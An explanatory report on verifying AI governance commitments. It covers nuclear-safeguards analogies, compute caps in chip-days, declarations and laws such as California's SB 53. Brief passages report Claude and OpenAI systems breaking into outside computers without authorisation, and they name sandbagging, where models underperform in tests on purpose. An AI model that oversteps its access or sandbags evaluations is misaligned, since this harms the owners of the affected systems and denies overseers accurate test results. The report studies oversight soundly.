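# Verifying AI governance commitments by checking declarations, open sources and independent measurements against one another

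## What it means to verify an AI commitment, and the three kinds of information

Verifying an AI commitment means checking, with evidence, whether a state or company is keeping a promise it made about AI. A company may promise to test a model before releasing it, and a state may promise to report its largest data centers or to keep civilian computers out of military work. No single source can settle whether they do so. A company's own report may be wrong or incomplete, a satellite image shows a building but not the software running in it, and inspectors see only the sites they know about and can enter. Recent proposals therefore borrow a method from nuclear inspection and compare what the parties report, what anyone can find in public, and what inspectors measure for themselves.

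### Commitment, verification and enforcement

A commitment here is a promise by a state or company about its AI activity, whether in a treaty, a law or a voluntary pledge. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains a recent set of voluntary commitments. Nine heads of state or government and the leaders of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November 2026. The leaders of the United States and China did not sign. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place mechanisms for shutting the models down, including during training and internal use.

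Verification means finding out whether the parties do what they promised. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, defines it as confirming that actors comply with agreed rules, whether voluntary or binding. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists on the most capable general-purpose models, defines it more loosely as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions. The brief adds that checking must not compromise the AI system's security or reveal proprietary information, a condition that makes verification hard for AI.

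Enforcement is a separate step that others take once they know about a violation. In the nuclear case, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council, not the agency, imposed sanctions. With AI hardware, verification and enforcement could overlap, since some verification technologies could also prevent violations, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. A chip that can report what it is computing is technically close to one that can block the computation, but a government might accept the first and reject the second.

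The Board lists several purposes for verification, including catching violators, deterring violations and letting honest parties demonstrate their honesty. The last matters most between rivals, because a government that cannot see what a competitor is doing tends to plan for the worst, but secrecy is also the greatest obstacle to it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares the problem to arms control, noting that states fear other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. Both have reasons to hide things even when they are keeping their commitments, so secrecy alone is poor evidence of cheating.

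### Who has a mandate today

No international body has a mandate to verify AI commitments across states. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established the two nearest equivalents, which deal only with non-military AI. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise existing research in a yearly report that may not prescribe policy. The second is the Global Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year to discuss AI. The resolution gives neither body the right to demand information from a company or to enter a data center.

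Other arrangements are only partial. The European Union enforces its AI Act on companies that sell models in its market, but this is regional law and doesn't check what states have promised one another. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Any powers its members give it will apply only to them. The Paris signatories called for immediate results on verification, but the oversight they agreed to comes from national authorities and independent evaluators.

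Several governments want more than this. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks that would include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). For now a verifying body for AI, meaning an international organisation that gathers and judges the evidence, exists only in proposals, which differ on who should run it.

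### Two traditions of nuclear verification

Most of those proposals are modelled on weapons control, where three organisations come up often. The IAEA, in Vienna, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and weapons stores under a treaty that bans chemical arms. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), still a preparatory commission because its treaty is not in force, runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions by their tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces.

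In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification and complains that people working on AI often confuse them. One is the IAEA's work inside states, which establishes that a civilian programme is civilian. Its central task is to detect, in good time, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the IAEA (2015) defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive (8 kilograms for plutonium). A state fails this verification if it refuses the agency's controls, known as safeguards, or if inspectors catch it breaking them.

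The other kind is used between states, usually rivals, that have agreed on a limit and want to know whether each is keeping to it. Its form depends on the treaty. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gate of a missile plant in the other's territory. The nuclear test ban relies on remote sensors for now, because on-site inspections aren't possible until the treaty enters into force.

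Both have counterparts in AI. Harack imagines a state showing that its civilian computers really do civilian work, which resembles the IAEA's task. He also imagines a state showing that it is not building a forbidden kind of system, such as a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), which is closer to arms control. The choice affects what inspectors look for. Someone checking for military use of a civilian data center needs to know what the computers are doing and for whom, whereas a cap on the size of AI projects applies to armies and start-ups alike. AI also lacks an equivalent of the 8 kilograms, because there is no agreed amount of computing at which concern should begin.

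The IAEA is also a difficult template because the United States and China, which lead in AI, are two of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, where the agency applies safeguards only under voluntary offers. Its conclusions there cover nuclear material in "selected facilities", a phrase quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If the two countries gave an AI agency access to every large American and Chinese data center, they would be granting more than they have given the IAEA. The precedents for intrusive checks on a great power come mainly from treaties between Washington and Moscow. Panda and McKeon judge that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, although technology has also limited it, and they expect the same for AI.

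### Three streams of information

The IAEA has limits as an institution, but its way of handling evidence is well developed. The agency's *Information collection and evaluation* describes three streams of information. States provide the great majority of the information, in accounts of their nuclear material, advance notices of transfers and designs of their facilities. The agency collects the second stream itself, largely by inspecting sites. The third is everything else: scientific papers, government documents, operators' publications, commercial satellite images, and a very small amount of information that other states or organisations volunteer.

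Analysts first check whether a state's declarations agree with one another, then whether they agree with what the agency has collected and with the third stream. If they find an inconsistency, the agency consults the state and takes further action if needed. Analysts also use one stream to guide their work on the others. For example, they use satellite images both to evaluate what a state has reported and to plan the next visit. These checks test whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it contains is true, and complete, meaning that it contains everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the declared place and counting. Completeness is harder to test, because they have no declared place to visit for an item that was left out.

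Krawec says the agency works because it compares these streams, and she recommends the same structure for AI. Her three categories are voluntary disclosures, third-party activities such as inspections or the monitoring of computing, and open sources. The table compares the two systems, using the terms declarations, independent measurements and open-source information.

| Kind of information | In nuclear safeguards | For AI |
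|---|---|---|
| Declarations: what a state or company reports about itself | Accounts of nuclear material, notices of transfers, facility designs | Chip inventories, reports of training runs, published model documentation |
| Independent measurements: what the verifying body collects itself | Inspections, material samples, monitoring instruments | Inspections, chip counts, power readings, tests of models, interviews |
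| Open-source information: what anyone can lawfully obtain | Satellite images, scientific papers, operators' publications | Satellite images, building permits, trade data, news, company statements |

The comparison with the IAEA is inexact because states must by law supply most of what they tell the agency, while an AI developer today can mostly choose what to tell an international audience. Declarations are therefore harder to obtain than open-source information for AI, the reverse of the nuclear case. Krawec rated a public database of open-source information on AI as highly feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Wider voluntary reporting by developers got a medium rating. Mandatory inventories of the hardware in each data center, the closest equivalent of the nuclear accounts on which the IAEA's system is based, got a low rating because they need a central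 body with the power to demand them. AI verification would have to begin with open-source information, which plays only a supplementary part in the nuclear system.

The three kinds of information also help only if they are separate. If a company announces the size of its new data center and ten newspapers repeat the figure, there is still only one source. A second source corroborates a claim only if it does not depend on the first and could have contradicted it. Much of the work of weighing evidence is therefore tracing where each figure came from.

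### Why most proposals start from chips

Nuclear inspectors measure nuclear material, and most proposals for verifying AI commitments would measure compute, the computing power used to train and run models. In training, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. A training run is one complete round of this process, and its size is usually given in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

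Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which stands for the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training. Real training runs achieve only part of that, often around 40%. The size of a run is then a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

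For 40,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak, this gives about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The same chips also draw a measurable amount of electricity, which for a whole data center is tens or hundreds of megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts). An H100 with its share of the servers, networking and cooling needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 40,000 of them need about 56 megawatts. An analyst can use this conversion to compare a declared number of chips with the capacity of a grid connection or a meter reading. The conversion depends on the chip model, since newer chips perform more operations per watt.

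The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for starting with compute. It is necessary, because frontier models need huge amounts of it; the Board estimates that training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade. It is detectable, because large-scale development uses big clusters of machines, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. It is excludable, meaning that someone can withhold it, because chips are physical objects and can't be copied the way files can. It is quantifiable, in operations per second, in memory or in the connections between devices. And it is concentrated, since only a few companies have enough of it and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Records from one firm's factories could therefore cover much of the world's supply.

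These reasons vary in strength. Necessity weakens over time because better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. A fixed limit that catches today's leaders may therefore miss followers a few years later. Excludability would connect verification to enforcement, but the Board acknowledges that it also makes compute contested, as some countries already restrict exports of key hardware. Detection also has gaps, because developers can rent capacity in another country and smugglers can divert chips before they reach the data center that ordered them.

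Compute also measures how much a party could do, but gives little evidence of what it did. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. The Board accepts that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their models, and that techniques for examining a model's inner workings cannot yet prove much to an outsider. Counting chips would not test the Paris promise about shutdown mechanisms. It suits commitments about quantity and location, where the three streams can most readily be used to correct one another.

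### An invented case

Suppose a country has promised to declare every data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. It declares one with 40,000 H100s. Analysts at the verifying body find a public permit for a 150-megawatt grid connection at the site, nearly three times the 56 megawatts those chips should need. This open-source information gives them reason to doubt the declaration.

Inspectors visit the site and count 40,000 chips in one hall, then find a second hall empty, awaiting an expansion. The analysts had mistaken planned capacity for installed capacity, and the inspectors' independent count corrects that mistake. But the inspectors' own power meter reads 31 megawatts with every machine at full load, which is too low for the chips they counted. The country's declaration reveals the measurement error. Its site plan shows a second power line, which the inspectors had overlooked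 and which carries the other 25 megawatts.

Some months later, an analyst finds a trade record of 20,000 more H100s delivered to a town where the country has declared nothing. The importer may have resold them in small lots, or the declaration may have been incomplete even though every figure in it was correct. Another visit to the declared site cannot show which explanation is right.

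## Turning a commitment into claims that can be checked

The country in that example had made an unusually testable promise. Because it included a figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the analysts knew what to count and how high a count would matter. Few promises about AI are this specific, so a verifying body's first task is to rewrite each one as claims about things someone can observe. A usable claim specifies an object (a chip, a training run, a signed contract), a threshold, a date and what would count as a violation. Without a description of a violation, two governments can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone broke the promise.

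The drafting is slow, and Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI, offers a useful test for a draft: what must someone observe, who must reveal it, what else would the observer learn, and would a violation be discovered in time to matter?

### A weak case: the White House Accord

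On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Later White House statements refer to xAI as SpaceX. The accord is about AI in general, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should assess it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. None of this is legally required. Trump called the accord "morally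 binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it deliberately light-touch.

The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee.

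An outsider could confirm parts of this by New Year's Day. Anyone can read the timetable, because it is an announcement. If a company names its auditor, the auditor can confirm or deny the contract, which makes it a second source, though the company pays it. The internal team is harder to confirm, because a company could rename a group it already has. The January items are weaker still. A company could meet the pledge on internal standards by adopting very undemanding ones, and a company that promised only to aim for a committee meeting would not break its promise if the committee never met.

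An outsider could confirm every item and still not know whether the controls work. The auditors should know, but they report to the company's board, and Stan points out that they have no deadline.

The commitment's wording also makes it hard to check. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies had good reason to promise this, since Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. But nobody can tell whether access was "unexpected" unless the company recorded beforehand what it expected. In a checkable version, the company would log every connection a model makes outside its test environment and report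 any unauthorised one within, say, 72 hours. An unreported break-in would then be a violation, and the owner of the affected system could expose it without the company's help.

The promise to hire an auditor can be rewritten in the same way:

- By 31 December 2026 the company has a contract with an auditor that earns less than 5% of its income from that company.
- The auditor may test any model before the company puts it to use, inside or outside the company.
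- The auditor delivers its first report to the verifying body by 30 June 2027.
- The company breaks the promise if it misses either date, refuses a test, or leaves a reported fault unrepaired for 90 days.

These numbers are invented and open to negotiation. They matter because two people with the same documents would reach the same answer.

### A strong case: a cap on training compute

A cap on training compute is much closer to a checkable claim from the start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a detailed example in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and want to halt progress towards superintelligence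 because they think it could cause human extinction. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need neither. Other proposals set the cap as high as 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

Inspectors can't observe FLOPs directly, so they would have to convert the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP into chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip working for one day. At 40% of its peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day, so reaching the cap would take about 29,000 chip-days.

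| Threshold in FLOP | H100 chip-days | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days | 17 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 290,000 | 50 years | 290 days | 7 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.9 million | 500 years | 8 years | 72 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 29 million | 5,000 years | 79 years | 2 years |

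The table includes a column for 16 chips because Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Under this rule, inspectors can count chips instead of trying to reconstruct what happened inside a computer. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a threshold can limit either total compute (FLOP) or processing speed (FLOP per second), and the 16-chip rule in effect limits speed. It helps enforce the upper threshold, which 16 chips would need five years to reach, but does little to enforce the lower one, which they could pass in 18 days with no inspector present.

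A treaty would also have to say what counts as one run. The FLOP count has to include all the training a model has inherited, or a developer could stop at 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, save the model and resume a month later under a new name. A developer could also split a run across sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips add up to about 1,000, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month if they can work together over long distances. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency. They say they chose this pessimistic assumption so that their conclusions hold even if verification turns out to be hard.

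The 29-day figure also depends on arithmetic precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using 8-bit numbers would shorten the time to about 15 days. The text would need to state how to count each kind of operation and which chips it covers.

Even a well-defined threshold becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a little over four years after signature, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could produce what had taken 10<sup>24</sup>. This rate is a historical average, and a single invention can reduce the requirement much more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2. The cap therefore needs a review date and someone with the power to lower it.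 Scher and colleagues would give decisions to a small council led by the United States and China, partly because a few members can change the rules faster than many.

### Which commitments are easiest to check

A promise not to do something is harder to verify than a promise to do something. A company can show that it has an auditor by presenting the auditor, but a state that promises not to train models above a cap has no comparable evidence to offer. The verifying body can only look wherever such a run could have happened and find none, so the reliability of its conclusion depends on how complete its list of places is. Most of the commitments that matter in arms control are promises not to do something, and the table ranks five types of AI commitment with this difficulty in mind.

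| Commitment, easiest first | Example of a claim to check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks and locations | This site holds 40,000 H100s, and no undeclared site holds more than 10,000 | Chips missing from every declaration |
| Size of training runs | No run this year exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The same chips can do permitted or prohibited work |
| Safety testing before release | An outside tester had the final model for 30 days before release | A test can take place and still be poor |
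| Limits on research | Nobody in the country developed a prohibited training method | Many experiments need only a few chips |
| Military use | No weapon chooses targets with a prohibited system | States will not open their weapons to inspectors |

Chips come first because they stay in place long enough to be counted, and a second team can repeat the count. A finished training run leaves only records. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include building and installing special devices that check what the chips are doing.

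Scher and colleagues are more optimistic than Harack and colleagues, and think the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient if states implemented it now. The two groups differ largely in the access they assume. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and require operators to switch off hardware where doubt remained. Harack and colleagues look for methods that could work even in data centers that handle military and intelligence secrets, where few governments would accept permanent foreign inspectors. Two states that did accept them could check claims about training runs as reliably as claims about chip stocks.

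Safety testing could arguably rank higher, because its outward facts are easy to check. The release date is public, the tester can confirm that it had access, and a digital fingerprint of the model's files can show that the company released the version that was tested. The quality of the testing is harder to check. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could, among the open challenges in testing models. A commitment to test before release also leaves a gap, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before it sells access to anyone.

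Limits on research are harder to check because research can require very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the technical innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The 16-chip rule would not help either, because it permits twice as many chips.

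Inspectors have some advantages. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to notice. The people with the necessary skills probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview a good share of them. Scher also expects a legal ban to cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Automation could undo some of these advantages. If AI systems do the research, a violator can copy them freely and needs few people who might reveal the work. But intensive monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than intensive monitoring of researchers.

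Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, and those he puts first for secret projects depend on people, starting with whistleblowers. He leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit, so inspectors do not yet have a specific claim to check. Scher and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which inspectors would compare each permitted medium-sized training run with a list of approved methods and treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of prohibited research. This check would catch only researchers who bring their results to a monitored facility.

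Secrecy makes rules on military use hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort, the worst result in their comparison. Weapons move around, so an inspector can't rely on finding the same machine in the same place. A government that let a rival examine the software would also show the rival how to defeat the weapon. Daley takes this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A narrower promise, such as keeping one declared data center civilian, avoids part of the problem because the state can keep its weapons somewhere else.

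### How much assurance is enough

No method will catch every violation, so the parties need to decide how much doubt they can accept. The IAEA does this by defining how large a loss of nuclear material matters and how soon inspectors must notice it. The first, called the significant quantity, is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The second, called timely detection, depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency's goal is about one month for separated plutonium, which is nearly ready for use, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

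A compute cap can supply the same two numbers. The threshold corresponds to the significant quantity, and the time a given site needs to reach it determines how often inspectors must visit. Under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a yearly visit to a 16-chip site would come long before the site could exceed the cap. Monthly visits to a declared site with 40,000 chips would be nearly useless, because the operator could finish a prohibited run in 17 hours. Under a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same site would need 72 days, so monthly visits would be reasonable. A strict cap therefore requires continuous monitoring of the largest known sites and a search for small hidden ones.

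Noticing a violation in time is useful only if the other parties can still respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan can be criticized for letting states keep their existing chips. A government that abandoned the agreement could quickly begin a large training run, whereas rebuilding dismantled infrastructure might take a decade or more. They accept this risk so that existing models can keep doing useful work, and they rely on the other parties' willingness to act.

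Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Both could continue to develop AI, and the aim would be to avoid surprise. A missed violation would do less harm than under a ban, so the parties could tolerate more doubt about compliance. But a country that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to warn the other.

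Governments have had to decide before how much assurance is enough. Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, since every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert.

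Some invented figures show what was at stake. Suppose that instruments record 20 doubtful tremors a year and that one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose at random, three visits have a 15% chance of finding it and seven have a 35% chance. If there is one secret test a year for five years, the chance of catching at least one rises to 56% with three visits a year and 88% with seven. Real inspectors would do better, because they would visit the sites of the most suspicious tremors first. Neither number of visits would have made detection close to certain in a single year, but either might have deterred a government planning a long series of tests.

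The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow each year. They were four apart, though that was not their only dispute. These disagreements led them to leave underground tests, the category that needed inspections, out of the treaty they signed later that year. Neither country then had to hide its underground tests, and both continued them until around 1990.

The episode supports Panda and McKeon's advice against building verification around the worst case. The more dangerous a technology is, they observe, the harder governments find it to stop thinking about the worst scenarios. Fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning, and they see similar fears in AI, about a superintelligence that escapes control or a rival that crosses a key threshold first. Daley describes how such fears can reinforce themselves during negotiations. More assurance requires more access,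 which reveals more secrets. If the parties restrict access to protect them, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand still more assurance.

Scher and colleagues make a serious opposing argument. They want to prevent even one data center capable of training a superintelligence from escaping monitoring, and they reject voluntary reporting because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. If a single hidden run could end in extinction, a 90% chance of finding it is too low, and the comparison with nuclear test bans fails because one undetected test would not have destroyed either side.

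That argument justifies a very strict standard only for the commitment it concerns, not for a promise to declare large data centers or to test models before release, where a missed violation does limited damage and inspectors may catch the next one. Even a ban on superintelligence should be compared with what would happen if talks failed, and without an agreement no data center would be monitored. If inspectors find nine in ten hidden sites, there are still fewer places for a dangerous run, provided that governments do not assume every site has been found and relax their precautions.

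## Declarations: what states and companies report, and how the numbers are audited

Inspectors would learn about most data centers from their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations parties make when they join an agreement, so a search would only have to find what those declarations left out. A declaration requires little of the verifying body, but it comes from the party with the most to hide. Its value as evidence depends on how many other records an auditor can compare it with.

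### What a useful declaration contains

A nuclear facility gives the IAEA an itemised list of its material. Each entry covers the material's type, quantity, location and form, and any change since the last report, according to Krawec. An AI version would list a data center's chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment.

Such a list describes a single day, but most commitments concern what happens over months. A useful declaration would therefore have five parts. Someone other than the declaring party usually holds a record related to each part.

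| Part of the declaration | What the party reports | Who else may hold a record |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | Every chip by model, serial number and site on the day the agreement starts | Chip maker, server assembler |
| Facility design | Floor plan, power supply, cooling, network links | Builder, grid operator, permit office |
| Transfers | Each purchase, sale, move and scrapping, with its date | Buyer or seller, customs offices |
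| Large training runs | Planned dates, chips and FLOP, then the actual figures | The cloud company that owns the chips |
| Safety tests | Model version, tester, dates, results | The outside tester |

The last column matters most for completeness, because those records can reveal a chip that is missing from the list.

The inventory should list physical chips by model and leave the conversion into H100-equivalents to the verifying body. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. These amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, so counting each H20 as an H100 would overstate capacity almost sevenfold. The conversion also depends on what the chips are used for, because the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at answering users' questions but far worse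 at training.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, so a declaration by chip owners alone would show little about who trained which models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research organisation that tracks AI, for example, attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. If the cloud company and the developer both report the same rental, an auditor can compare their accounts, but should count the chips only once in any total.

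A signed declaration also gives the other parties something definite to enforce. If a government lists 40,000 chips at a site and 5,000 of them are not there, it has broken its reporting duty, and inspectors can prove this without finding out what the missing chips were used for.

### Voluntary reports and compulsory inventories

Krawec assessed two of the IAEA's reporting tools for use in AI. She considered how complex each would be, whether it needed cooperation between states, who would be willing to adopt it, and how long it would take.

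Under the voluntary reporting scheme, states give the IAEA information that their legal duties do not cover, such as shipping routes or transactions too small to require a report. They can also report monthly or quarterly where the rules require only one report a year. AI developers could similarly publish summaries of their compute use, incidents of misuse, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Krawec rates this moderately feasible. It needs no new institution, and developers already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. But such a scheme would last only as long as companies wanted to take part. She suggests that the threat of legislation would help, since companies might disclose more to avoid stricter rules.

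The compulsory hardware inventory is rated low mainly because no body exists that could demand one. The list would be fairly easy to produce, since an operator has to know what equipment it is running. Krawec proposes keeping it confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations, which might make companies more willing to supply it. If the United States and China agreed to create a verification body, the main reason for the low rating would disappear, but voluntary reporting would still depend on each company's goodwill.

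### What developers already report

Under current laws, developers report on their models and safety practices, but none of the main reporting duties requires them to list their chips. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare training runs, since they must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Developers that sign the Act's code of practice also maintain a safety framework, which explains how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. They must send the Commission's AI Office every update to the framework (Zhu 2026, *Silent Revision*). The office can check what developers report by requesting documents and evaluating models itself.

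Whether developers report honestly also depends on the legal consequences of telling the truth. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines rules that make developers describe their training data, and finds enforcement weak in both Europe and California. A developer that admits to using certain data may expose itself to copyright or privacy claims, so it may rationally prefer the penalty for not disclosing, which in California is at most $2,500 per violation. A chip declaration could create the same incentive if a truthful answer revealed smuggled hardware. To remove that incentive, an agreement would need either a penalty for false declarations that exceeds the penalty for what they conceal, or an amnesty for chips that a party declares at the start.

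California's main law on frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025).

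Some reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the contents of these brief reports: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review. This summary partly covers the period when a company is using a powerful model it has not released.

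The office reviews the incident reports, but nobody routinely checks whether a company has reported everything or follows its own framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise finds no requirement for an independent audit and no dedicated regulator.

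SB 53's definition of an incident has also proved too narrow. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply when an OpenAI system broke into outside computers in 2026. A company can therefore comply fully with a reporting law and still leave out the event outsiders most want to know about. Likewise, a state could comply with a treaty without declaring a new chip if the treaty's list of covered chips omitted it.

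California is moving towards independent checks. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for compulsory outside testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for wider incident reporting. The governor had already signed one law on organisations that assess AI systems for safety and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. If the legislature adopts the recommendations, California will have people whose job is to challenge companies' reports. Today, only researchers and journalists who choose to examine system cards do this for them.

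### How companies have reported on their own promises

Companies made an earlier set of eight commitments to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers, and scored 16 companies on each, giving 480 scores. A company got a point only if material it had deliberately published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described.

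The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and their conduct may have been better or worse. A company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret would score zero, while one that published a false account would score a point. Some zeros also reflect poor drafting, because companies that mostly did not develop models signed the same promise about model weights as those that did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report their progress, for example after six months.

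Zhu studied whether companies' safety commitments stay the same over time, collecting every retrievable public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and tracing 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. In 64% of cases, the account did not identify what had changed and in which direction. In 30%, it mentioned neither the commitment nor its general class.

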